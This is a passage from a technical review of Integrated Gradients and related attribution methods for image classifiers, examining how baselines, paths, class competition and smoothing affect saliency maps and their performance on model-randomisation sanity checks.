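A noise baseline may not improve the rank correlation at all. If the trained and randomised networks share a noise image, both maps contain the same random multiplier. With pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of $\log|v - x'|$ is 1.25, and the approximate correlation of two unrelated absolute maps is $1.25/(1.25+1.23) \approx 0.50$, slightly more than with a black baseline. With a new noise image for each map, the correlation is only about 0.01. The choice between sharing and redrawing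 the noise image could determine the result of the test.

A single noise image makes the map depend on chance, so researchers usually average over several. For a linear model, this brings back the copy of the input, because averaging over $K$ noise images gets closer to using a mid-grey baseline as $K$ grows. Their average still varies around mid-grey with a standard deviation of $0.29/\sqrt{K}$ per pixel, which is 0.14 for the four images that Xu and colleagues used and 0.03 for a hundred. In a deep network, the gradients differ between paths, which would again weaken this effect.

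If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, the multiplier is the photograph minus its blurred version. Next to a sharp edge where pixel values jump from 0.2 to 0.8, the blurred value is about 0.5, so the multiplier is about −0.3 on the dark side and 0.3 on the bright side. Far from the edge it is zero. The multiplier therefore shows a thick outline instead of the full photograph, and heavier blurring widens the outline until it fills whole objects.

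**Training images.** *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) describes Expected Gradients as averaging IG over baselines drawn from the training set. For a linear model, this equals IG with the average training image as its baseline. A large set of varied photographs averages to something close to uniform grey, so photographs should again produce the mid-grey copy. For digits, a black pixel in the middle of the image would get a score because other digits have strokes there, but a border pixel would still get almost nothing because it is black in almost every training image.

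*GNN-VIEW* comes closest to testing this method. It also uses an average as the baseline, but the attributions for its weather model are confined to a small area, so we can't infer from its result what would happen on photographs.

### What baselines do to trained networks

The multiplier also visibly affects maps of trained networks. Xu and colleagues applied IG to a photograph of a baboon. With a black baseline, IG emphasised the baboon's light parts. With a greyscale version of the photograph as the baseline, so that the two images differed only in colour, IG focused on the pink face and bottom. They describe this as a bias of IG towards colour that depends on the contrast with the baseline.

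They also object to noise baselines. The path from a noise image to the photograph can pass through images with patterns found in neither the photograph nor a plain background, and the network may react to those patterns. They attribute spurious spots in IG's map of a starfish to this effect. Averaging over several noise images helps, but they call it a heuristic fix that requires more computation.

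*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) measured how well IG with different baselines located objects that annotators had marked. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Images and network | Black | Black and white | Two noise images |
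|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v2 | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retinal images, Inception v4 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Noise baselines were best on photographs and worst on retinal images, so no baseline is best for every kind of image. The score also can't replace a randomisation test, because a simple edge detector that uses no network scored 0.606 on Open Images, higher than IG with any of the three baselines.

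### Changing the path

A path method multiplies each slope by the rate at which the pixel is changing at that point of the path, then adds up the products:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

On IG's straight-line path, each pixel changes at a constant rate equal to the input multiplier, $x_i - x'_i$. On other paths the rate varies, but it still integrates to $x_i - x'_i$. The choice of path therefore makes no difference in a linear model, but in a deep network it can change which gradients count most for each pixel.

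**Blur IG.** Xu and colleagues use a path from a heavily blurred version of the photograph to the sharp one. The blurred image serves as the baseline, so the method needs no separate one. They chose blurring because a Gaussian blur does not create new structure as it gets stronger, whereas a path from a noise image can.

The multiplier is now the rate at which a pixel changes under blurring. Gaussian blurring follows the diffusion equation, the same one that describes how heat spreads. If $L$ is the image at blur level $\alpha$,

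$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \frac14 \nabla^2 L ,$$

where $\nabla^2 L$ is the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours. In one dimension it is the left neighbour plus the right neighbour minus twice the pixel itself. For a row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, it is 0, 0, 0.6, −0.6, 0 and 0. The Laplacian of a blurred image is a standard edge detector.

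The multiplier therefore shows the photograph's edges instead of copying the photograph. At strong blur levels it responds to large blobs instead of fine lines, so whole objects may also show up faintly. If the gradients are noise, a random network's Blur IG map should show speckled outlines and blobs, in addition to any edges that the architecture produces. This is hardly an improvement for the visual test, because a viewer can recognise a bird from its outline. Blur IG's inventors consider the edge filter a strength, since people and convolutional networks both rely on edges and textures, but they ran no randomisation test.

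On trained networks, Blur IG located objects in ImageNet photographs slightly better than IG with a black baseline (0.738 against 0.710) and did about as well on retinal images (0.831 against 0.828). One example suggests that Blur IG can find evidence that IG misses. For a container that the network correctly classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label seems to have been decisive.

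**Guided IG**, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it takes the features that have not yet reached their final value, selects the 10% with the smallest slopes, and moves only these towards the photograph. This is meant to avoid regions where the slopes are large but have little to do with the prediction.

The function $\min(x_1 + 2x_2, 6)$ from the first worked example shows the effect. With the input $(4, 2)$ and a baseline of zero, IG gives 3 to each feature. If Guided IG moves one feature at a time, it starts with $x_1$, which has the smaller slope, and the output rises from 0 to 4. Moving $x_2$ then adds 2 before the function reaches its ceiling. The attributions are 4 and 2, which still add up to 6.

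Guided IG redistributes credit between the pixels that change along the path, but a pixel that already equals its baseline value still gets none. Every other pixel's attribution is its distance from the baseline times its average gradient while it was moving. Guided IG chooses which pixels to move by their gradient, not their brightness, so in a random network the attribution magnitudes should still follow the photograph.

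Kapishnikov and colleagues did not run the randomisation test. On trained networks, Guided IG located objects better than IG on ImageNet, scoring 0.712 against 0.655. On the retinal images it scored only 0.619 against 0.833, until they forced the path to meet the straight line at 20 points, which raised its score to 0.863. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, noticed stark visual differences between Guided IG maps computed on a GPU and on a CPU. Anyone applying the randomisation test to Guided IG should therefore first check how similar two maps of the same trained network are.

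**Path-Sampled IG.** Kamalov and colleagues draw baselines at random from the straight line between the original baseline and the input, and average the resulting IG attributions. They prove that this is the same as giving the slopes different weights. If the baselines are spread evenly, the slope at position $\alpha$ gets the weight $\alpha$:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

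The attributions now sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the path. In the ceiling example, each feature gets 1.125, for a total of 2.25 instead of 6.

Kamalov and colleagues' method keeps the input multiplier. Where the slopes are constant along the path, every attribution is exactly half of IG's, so the rescaled map is identical to IG's. The copy of the input should therefore still appear in the map. They did not test this, as their experiments use only three toy functions of three variables.

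The Path-Sampled IG paper shows that the method reduces the variance of the attributions to a third if the slopes contain independent noise, but the signal shrinks as well. With a constant true slope $\mu$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the IG average, IG's relative noise is $\sigma/\mu$. Path-Sampled IG has a signal of $\mu/2$ and noise of $\sigma/\sqrt3$, so after rescaling to the same signal, its map is about 15% noisier than IG's. The weights would help if the important slopes lay near the input, but in the fireboat photograph the probability rises within the first fifth of the path, where the weights are below 0.2.

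### Reported passes

Two papers on related integration methods included the randomisation test. *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) randomised the weights of Inception v3 from the top layer down and concluded that its method was as sensitive to them as the plain gradient and IG. A reader who thinks that IG fails the visual test could take this result as evidence that the new method fails too.

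*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports that its method, which applies the integration repeatedly, passed both the cascading and the layer-by-layer forms of the test on VGG-19. For the cascading form, it gives a rank correlation averaged over 50,000 images, compared with 200 in the original workshop paper. But IG shows that a map can have a low rank correlation and still contain a visible copy of the input, so the evidence that the method passes visually comes only from the paper's example maps.

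On VGG-19, the input image does show up in the map of a method with a multiplier. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), Gradient times Input showed the structure of a bird whichever layer was randomised, while a version that makes the class labels compete for each pixel gave an almost blank map.

### Squared gradients in place of the multiplier

Completeness does not by itself require a multiplier. *IDGI* (2023) introduced Important Direction Gradient Integration, which takes the images along an existing path, such as IG's, and calculates how much the output changes at each step. It then divides this change among the features in proportion to their squared slopes. If $g_j$ is the gradient at step $j$ and $\Delta_j$ is the change in output from step $j$ to step $j+1$, feature $i$ gets

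$$\sum_j \frac{g_{j,i}^2}{\sum_k g_{j,k}^2}\,\Delta_j .$$

The idea behind the formula is that only movement along the gradient changes the output, at least for small steps, and any other movement is noise. To change the output by $\Delta_j$ along the gradient, feature $i$ has to move by $g_{j,i}\Delta_j / \sum_k g_{j,k}^2$. Multiplying this by the slope $g_{j,i}$ gives the share above.

The shares at each step add up to one, so the attributions add up to the total change in output for any number of steps. For the linear function $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 6)$, the features get nine tenths and one tenth of 9, or 8.1 and 0.9. This is the same ranking that local IG gives. The second feature's value of 6 affects the result only through the total.

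At each step, IDGI gives every feature a score with the same sign as $\Delta_j$, positive if the output rises and negative if it falls. For the function $3x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, IG gives 3 and −1, while IDGI gives 1.8 and 0.2, so a feature that lowered the output gets a positive score. If a network's output rises steadily along the path, the signed map has only one colour, so IDGI cannot be defended, as IG has been, by pointing to parts of a digit that change from positive to negative. IDGI also loses linearity because it squares the slopes.

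In a linear model with random weights, the IDGI map is the squared weights times a single number, so it contains no trace of the photograph, and black pixels get scores like any others. On a fully connected network for digits, the digit should therefore disappear from the map, apart from the image's small effect on which units switch on. This gives IDGI the strongest reason of any method in this group to be expected to pass the randomisation test while keeping completeness.

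The edges that come from the architecture should remain, and squaring could even strengthen them. In the one-dimensional network with the filter −0.5, 1 and −0.3, the gradient's magnitude is 0.2 in flat areas and up to 0.8 next to the step, so squaring raises the ratio from 4 to 16. In maps of trained networks, however, Singhi and Kumari observed that IDGI's maps looked more patch-like and did not highlight the edges as the underlying methods did.

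The main text of *IDGI* contains no randomisation test. The nearest evidence is Singhi and Kumari's comparison of maps for the two highest-ranked classes on Inception v3. Changing the explained class swaps one set of trained output weights for another, so it resembles a mild form of randomising the top layer. With IDGI, the maps highlighted the object of each class slightly better. Singhi and Kumari also found that IDGI depends more on the number of steps than the underlying methods do, because its formula relies on the output being nearly linear within each step.

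**Entropy-Regularized IG.** Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, argue that direct squaring lets single extreme slopes dominate the map. They keep the division of $\Delta_j$ among the features but calculate the shares with a softmax:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k^2/\tau)} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares spread. A very high temperature gives every feature the same share, and a very low one gives everything to the feature with the largest slope. They recommend a value of about 3. The shares again add up to one, so completeness holds, and the input multiplier is gone. The baseline then affects only the path, which may be why other constant baselines gave results close to black's in their comparison.

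The test result should depend on how the maps are displayed. Adebayo and colleagues draw random weights from a narrow normal distribution, which can make the gradients of a random network very small. If $g_i^2$ is tiny compared with $\tau$, all shares are nearly equal and the map is almost uniform. But rescaling each map from its smallest to its largest value would stretch the tiny differences to full contrast, and the viewer would see a map of the squared gradients, including any edges. Cosine similarity would instead hide these differences, because it is close to 1 for any two nearly uniform maps.

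Myana and colleagues evaluate faithfulness, object localisation, noise, and stability under small changes to the input, but not randomisation. On ResNet-101, their maps overlapped with the marked objects about twice as much as IG's (0.162 against 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1), and IDGI's overlapped far less (0.021). Their method also did better than IG on two of three faithfulness measures, so removing the multiplier did not generally make this trained network's maps less faithful.

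They also tried to restore the lost signs by multiplying each share by the sign of its slope. Scores whose sign flips along the path then cancel. Overlap with the marked objects rose on all six networks, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but faithfulness and stability worsened on all six. The signed shares no longer add up to one, so this version, like local IG, loses completeness.

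## Repairs that change how scores are combined

Changing the multiplier, the baseline or the path changes IG's attributions. We can also leave the attributions as they are and combine them differently before drawing the map. Researchers have compared them across classes, summed them over groups of pixels, and averaged them over noisy copies of the image.

### Competition among classes

Arushi Gupta and Sanjeev Arora start from the observation that one image produces similar Gradient times Input maps for every class. For a handwritten 3, their network's maps for "3", "5" and "7" all clearly showed the 3. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, they attribute this to incidental features such as sharp edges, which also survive randomisation, and they filter these out by letting the classes compete for each feature:

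1. Compute a map for every class the network knows, not only for the predicted one.
2. For each feature, compare its attributions in all the maps.
3. Keep the predicted class's attribution if it is positive and the highest of all, or negative and the lowest of all.
4. Set every other attribution in the predicted class's map to zero.

Here is the rule applied to four features and three classes, for a network that predicts "3".

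| Feature | Map for "3" | Map for "5" | Map for "7" | Map for "3" after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second feature supports "3", but it supports "5" even more, so Gupta and Arora consider it less relevant to "3", or even irrelevant.

The comparison only makes sense if all the maps use the same unit. Completeness ensures this because the attributions in each map add up to that class's logit, so an attribution of 2 means two points of logit in any map. Gradient times Input has this property exactly in ReLU networks without biases, where it equals IG with a zero baseline. There is no proof for networks with biases, but Gupta and Arora plotted the sums against the logits for a random photograph on VGG-19 and found a roughly linear relationship.

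After the competition, the map is no longer complete. In the example, its attributions add up to 2 instead of 3. Adding the same function to every logit can also change the map, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts a feature's attributions for all classes by the same amount. If the first feature's attributions all fell by 5, they would be −1, −4 and −6. The one for "3" would still be the highest, but the rule would delete it because it is negative. Subtracting the average over the classes before the comparison would solve this problem.

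### Why random attributions vanish

According to Gupta and Arora, each of the $k$ classes in a randomised network is equally likely to have the highest attribution for a given pixel, so the pixel becomes zero with probability $1 - 1/k$. This leaves out the attributions that survive because they are the lowest. Suppose that a feature's attributions for the $k$ classes are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. A given class has the highest attribution with probability $1/k$, and the highest one is positive unless all $k$ are negative, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The same holds for the lowest, so an attribution survives with probability

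$$\frac{2}{k}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right).$$

| Number of classes | Surviving share | Attributions left out of 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 112,900 |
| 10 | 20% | 30,100 |
| 100 | 2% | 3,010 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 301 |

Randomising the output layer guarantees the independence that the formula assumes. With the lower layers fixed, a feature's attribution for a class is a sum weighted by that class's output weights, and the test draws these separately for each class. The formula is therefore exact after the first step of the cascade, although all the lower layers still have their trained weights. This holds for both IG and Gradient times Input. The figure of 301 is an average, and neighbouring pixels may survive or vanish together.

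A similar limit applies to trained networks. Each feature has only one highest and one lowest attribution across the classes, so at most two classes can keep it. In any network, the average class therefore keeps at most a share $2/k$ of the features, and the predicted class can exceed this share only if other classes fall below it.

With enough classes, competition makes the copy of the photograph too sparse to see, but the surviving attributions still contain it because their size follows the input multiplier. In the noise model, the speckle in a five-by-five patch of the full absolute map was about 9% of the patch's brightness. With ten classes, only about 15 of the patch's 75 attributions survive and the speckle rises to about 25%, so large shapes should still be recognisable. With 1,000 classes, most patches are empty and the map consists of scattered dots.

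MNIST has ten classes, and its black pixels already have zero attributions. In a random network, about 30 of the roughly 160 stroke pixels would survive, all on the digit.

### Why a trained network keeps more

Gupta and Arora argue that the rule does not blank the maps of trained networks, because a trained network's gradient is correlated with the image. By completeness, the dot product of the gradient and the image is the logit, and the predicted class has a high logit, often two or four times those of the other classes. With both vectors scaled to length one, they found a dot product of 0.1 to 0.2 for the predicted class, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated random vectors with 10,000 entries.

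They then simulated two classes whose gradients overlap on half of the features. After the competition, a substantial part of the predicted class's logit remained in both halves. They also point out that large gradients are concentrated in a few places. If each class has most of its logit in 20% of the features, two classes would compete for only about 4% of them.

Both arguments consider a single rival class, but an ImageNet network has 999. If each rival had its own random 20% of the features, practically every feature would belong to at least one rival. The correlation is also too weak to explain much. A product of 0.2 shifts the gradient of a typical feature by a fifth of its standard deviation, which raises the surviving share from 0.2% to about 0.24%.

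A more likely explanation is that the predicted class has larger gradients. Suppose the gradients of all classes are normally distributed noise, but those of the predicted class vary twice as much as the others. About 11% of its attributions then survive, or about 42% if its gradients vary four times as much. Randomising the output layer makes all the classes vary equally, and the share drops to 0.2%. Gupta and Arora don't report how much the gradients vary, so this is only a conjecture. If it is right, the competition uses a difference in size between the maps, which the usual display removes by rescaling each map separately.

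### The experiments

In the layer-by-layer test on VGG-19, Gupta and Arora's competitive maps were almost blank with both signed and absolute values. In the cascading test, they were almost blank as soon as the output layer was randomised, as the formula predicts.

Gupta and Arora also applied the rule to LRP maps on VGG-16, where it greatly reduced but did not eliminate the visible structure of a bird. For the data randomisation test, they trained a version of AlexNet on MNIST with shuffled labels until its accuracy exceeded 98%. The Gradient times Input map still showed a 3, and the competitive map did not. This result is better than the ten-class calculation suggests, but it comes from a single digit. They judged all these maps by eye and gave no similarity scores, including when they found the competitive maps of the trained VGG-19 about as good as those of Gradient times Input.

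In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) measured the effect of a similar rule on trained networks. They left out the input multiplier and kept a pixel's gradient only if it was higher for the predicted class than for any other. They turned the highest-scoring pixels black, recorded how often the prediction stayed the same, and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area is better. They compared ordinary absolute gradient maps, maps with only the positive gradients, and maps with competition.

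| Images and network | Absolute | Positive only | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Imagenette, small CNN | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Imagenette, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, pretrained ConvNeXt | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Competition never did better than dropping the negative gradients, so the improvement over absolute maps seems to come from taking the gradients' signs into account. Competition had one disadvantage: only about half of the pixels in its maps were non-zero, and the curve stopped falling once those ran out.

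That half is also a rough measure of how much a trained network keeps. Both datasets have ten classes, so each colour value would survive by chance with probability 0.1, and a pixel with three independent colour values would survive with probability 0.27. The predicted class therefore kept about twice as many pixels as expected by chance.

### Whether the rule passes by construction

A rule that deletes nearly all random attributions will produce a different map for a random network, however good or bad the original map was. For example, let $E$ be the output of an edge detector, scaled to sum to 1, and let the map for class $c$ be $y_c E$, where $y_c$ is the logit of the class. These maps satisfy completeness, but they all show the same edges and contain no information about where the network finds its evidence. Without competition, this method fails the visual test completely.

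Integrated Gradients passes the test when competition between classes is added. In the trained network, the predicted class has the highest logit and keeps every edge. When the output layer is random, the map for that same class is blank unless the class has the highest positive or lowest negative logit, which happens in only about 2 of 1,000 cases.

Guided backpropagation comes close to this extreme. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that, for a fine-tuned VGG-16 and photographs containing several kinds of object, the binarised guided backpropagation maps for two different classes in the same photograph were nearly identical. The paper concludes that the maps differ only in the size of their values, a difference that rescaling hides.

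The edge detector's result depends on explaining the same class before and after randomisation. If we instead explained whichever class the random network ranked highest, the edges would survive and the method would fail. A test of competitive maps should therefore include both choices of class.

The best reply to the objection is that a useful rule must both blank the random maps and preserve the trained ones, and Gupta and Arora devote much of their theory to preserving the trained maps. But the randomisation test can't be used to check whether the preserved part is correct. Gupta and Arora themselves call for subtler and less disruptive sanity checks.

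Three years later, both of them worked on a stricter criterion in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022). The criterion requires a method to produce a map for every label. The test shows the network only the highest-scoring pixels of a label's map, at many cut-offs, and averages the probability the network gives that label. This average should be neither much lower nor much higher than the label's probability for the full image.

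Maps often fail the second condition. One network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 for a photograph of a bird, but a map optimised for "frog" raised its average probability to about 0.71. Competition leaves the average class with almost no pixels, so it should help here. But the criterion also requires good maps for any other label the network gives a sizeable probability to, and competition may delete the features those labels share with the predicted one.

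### Applying competition to IG

Gupta and Arora expected their rule to help many methods, but tested it only on Gradient times Input and LRP. No published study appears to have applied it to IG. The rule suits IG in one respect, because IG satisfies completeness even in networks with biases.

The rule takes much more computation because it requires a path integral for every class. With 50 steps, IG needs 50 backward passes for one class and 50,000 for 1,000 classes. It still needs only 50 forward passes, since each one produces all the logits. Comparing only the ten highest-ranked classes would reduce the backward passes to 500, but about 20% of a random network's attributions would then remain, enough to show the large shapes of a photograph.

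Combining the classes before producing the map takes much less computation. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) explains the logit of one class minus the mean logit of all the others, and *CASE* (2025) removes from a class's gradient the part that it shares with rival classes. Both build on class activation maps, which are weighted sums of the activations in one layer of the network.

Subtracting logits wouldn't remove the copy of the photograph from IG's maps. IG is linear, so its map for the difference of two logits is the input multiplier times the difference of their averaged gradients. In a random network, the difference between two noisy gradients is also noise, so the map is still noise times the photograph. Competition succeeds only because it sets attributions to zero.

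Explaining the softmax probability $p_t$ instead of the logit $y_t$ involves a similar subtraction:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_c p_c\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes this as a weighted contrast between classes. Gupta and Arora also tried the gradients of the softmax outputs but did not get good maps.

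*GANMEX* (2020) brings the rival class into IG by using a generative network to produce the baseline, a version of the input that belongs to that class. IG then attributes the difference between the two images. *GANMEX* reports that only the maps with these baselines passed a cascading randomisation test, while Expected Gradients still roughly showed the shape of the digit. Under the noise model, the GANMEX maps probably passed because the multiplier is now the difference between two similar digits, so the strokes they share drop out.

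### Adding up signed attributions

Summing signed attributions lets random ones cancel, as in the text classifier, where summing over each word's embedding removed the copy. Suppose each of the $N$ attributions in a region is a consistent part $\mu$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The consistent parts add up to $N\mu$, but the standard deviation of the summed noise is only $s\sqrt{N}$, so summing raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. This factor is about 1.7 for the three colour channels of one pixel and about 17 for a region of 10 by 10 pixels, where $N$ is 300.

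In a random network, $\mu$ is zero and the average attribution of such a region shrinks to about $0.06s$. But the usual display divides each map by its own largest value, which undoes the shrinking. The table below shows this for four regions with $s = 1$.

| Region | Average, trained | Average, random | Trained, own scale | Random, own scale | Random, trained network's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
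| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.83 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The random network's map has as much contrast as the trained network's when each map is scaled separately, and it looks faint only when both maps share a scale.

Summing signed scores over a patch still helps a little when each map is rescaled separately. When we sum absolute values instead, the speckle averages out and a clear copy of the photograph emerges. A signed sum is a random number, and the standard deviation of its absolute value is about three quarters of the mean, however large the patch is. The rescaled map therefore shows random blotches, which are stronger on average where the photograph is bright. With a black baseline on MNIST, the blotches still cover only the digit.

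On a shared scale, the brightness of a random network's map depends on the spread of its random weights, which the tester chooses. If the weights are small enough, any method's map will look black on the trained network's scale, even the map of an edge detector multiplied by the logit. One way to avoid this is to divide the signed sum of each region by the sum of its absolute values. If a region's $N$ attributions are noise, the magnitude of this ratio is about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.06 for 300 attributions. If all the signs agree, it is 1. Multiplying all the weights of the output layer by ten doesn't change the ratio.

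Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested signed summing on trained networks. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for one class fell in the correct cell. IG's raw maps scored barely above chance. They then blurred the signed maps with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each attribution with a weighted average of its surroundings. The results on VGG-11 improved steadily as the filter widened, and positive and negative attributions, which had been mixed together, separated into different areas.

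The widest filter, 257 pixels across, did best. It averages over roughly 50,000 pixels, almost exactly the area of one cell, so the test may favour this width. The benefit of blurring also depends on the architecture. On ResNet-18, blurring helped IG but not Gradient times Input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a layer that recentres the activations and so can change the signs of the contributions.

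They did not run the randomisation test. A filter this wide would blur away a bird's outline in any network's map, but the result would be hard to score. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that coarse maps look more alike before and after randomisation simply because of their low resolution.

### Regions taken from the photograph

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) adds up IG's attributions over regions that follow the outlines in the image. It argues that individual attributions are unreliable, using constructed functions of two pixels that are equally important at the input. IG sometimes gives one of the pixels zero because of how the function behaves far from the input. Their sum is reliable because completeness fixes it.

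XRAI divides the photograph into segments of similar colour six times, from fine to coarse, and widens each segment by five pixels to include its edges. It computes IG with a black and a white baseline. Starting with an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment with the highest signed attribution per unit of area, and ranks the regions in the order they were added.

The signs of the attributions allow XRAI to separate objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the attributions for "cat" are both positive and negative on each animal, but their sum is positive over the cat and negative over the dog, because the dog lowers the softmax probability of "cat". The softmax therefore gives XRAI some competition between classes without computing a map for each class.

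XRAI computes its segments from the photograph, not the network, so randomising the network doesn't change them. A random network's map would still consist of neat pieces of the bird, ranked in a random order. Small segments would tend to rank first, because the average of 25 noisy pixels varies four times as much as the average of 400. Ranking also discards the size of the attributions, so some region always comes first, however weak the evidence for it.

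Kapishnikov and colleagues argue correctly that XRAI depends on the model because IG does, but this dependence doesn't rule out a visible copy of the input. Their only experimental evidence is a data randomisation test of IG with the two baselines, not of XRAI itself. On an image of a digit, a network trained on random labels gave scattered attributions, while one trained on the correct labels highlighted the digit.

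On trained networks, XRAI locates objects better than the IG maps it starts from, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.836 on ImageNet, compared with 0.729 for IG with the same baselines. Some of this gain may come from the segments, since they follow object outlines. Summing random attributions over the same segments would show how much, but the comparison does not include this control.

*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to show how the regions of an app's screen influence a network's prediction of whether a particular element is tappable. It notes that regions can leave out details that IG would show, and that XRAI's values are not comparable between examples, which makes a shared scale harder to define than for IG.

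### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad can average the maps of any attribution method, including IG, over noisy copies of the image. The Captum library implements it as Noise Tunnel, which *No Masks Needed* (2025) used with IG to get more stable maps.

For a linear model with weights $w$, the average over $N$ noisy copies is

$$\left(x_i + \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i} - x'_i\right) w_i ,$$

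where $g_{n,i}$ is the noise added to feature $i$ in copy $n$. The noise averages out and leaves ordinary IG, including the copy of the photograph. With 50 copies and noise of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel has a typical multiplier of 0.02, compared with 1 for a white pixel.

In a deep random network, the averaged gradient may differ from one noisy copy to the next. If the gradients are completely unrelated, all the attributions shrink by a factor of about seven, but rescaling hides the change. A black pixel is then about 15% as bright as a white one, so the digit is still easy to see. Averaging also doesn't remove edges that come from the architecture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that SmoothGrad maps of the plain gradient turn into a noisy edge detector during the cascade rather than pure noise.

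*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) ran the cascade on both XRAI and IG with SmoothGrad, using an Inception v3 trained on medical images. It measured the maps' rank correlation with the originals and their overlap with boxes that annotators had drawn around the abnormalities. Neither method's maps changed much, which the paper interprets as an undesirable invariance to the weights. Retraining the network on randomly flipped labels gave the same result. But the plain gradient didn't change much either, although Adebayo and colleagues had found it sensitive to the weights. The medical images or the measures may therefore explain part of the result.

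## Evidence on the points where the views part

If the copying view is right, the multiplier should also distort the maps of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly's defence matters in practice only if people can use the signs and sizes of the scores. The test's critics doubt that a good result shows that a map is useful.

### A watermark with three roles

Clark and colleagues compared maps of trained networks that had learned different things from nearly the same images. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a pale, translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the second, half of the cats and half of the dogs carried it, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each set.

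The networks trained with the informative watermark had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on test images of the same kind, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on images of the second kind scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image. The two groups had therefore learned different things, and a map that reflects what a network has learned should give the watermark much more weight in the first group.

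Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's 1,983 pixels by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means that the area is no more important than the rest. They did the same for the pixel values themselves and for a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector. These are the ratios, averaged over cats and dogs:

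| Source of the map | Watermark in the test image | No watermark in the test image |
|---|---|---|
| IG, informative watermark in training | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| IG, uninformative watermark in training | 1.68 | 1.04 |
| IG, no watermark in training | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 0.98 |
| Laplace filter | 1.69 | 1.06 |

They summarise the results with R², the share of the variation in the ratio that one factor accounts for. For IG, over all three groups of networks, R² is 0.64 for whether the watermark is present in the test image and 0.02 for whether it was informative in training. Across all five methods in the study (IG, GradientSHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of LRP), R² is between 0.45 and 0.67 for the watermark's presence and at most 0.03 for its informativeness in training.

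R² exaggerates the gap because it squares the differences. In the first two groups, adding the watermark to a test image raises IG's ratio by about 0.69, and having an informative watermark in training raises it by about 0.12. The first effect is about six times the second, but the square of the first is about 33 times the square of the second, in line with the R² values for these two groups (0.70 and 0.02). IG's maps do react to what the network has learned, but to see this, a viewer would have to notice that the watermark stands out 10% more in one map than in another.

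The multiplier can account for much of the rise. If the averaged gradient were equally large at every pixel, IG's ratio would equal that of the pixel values, 1.40. The ratios in the table suggest that the averaged gradient is roughly 1.2 times as large in the watermark as elsewhere when the watermark was uninformative in training, 1.3 times when it was informative, and 1.7 times when the network had never seen it.

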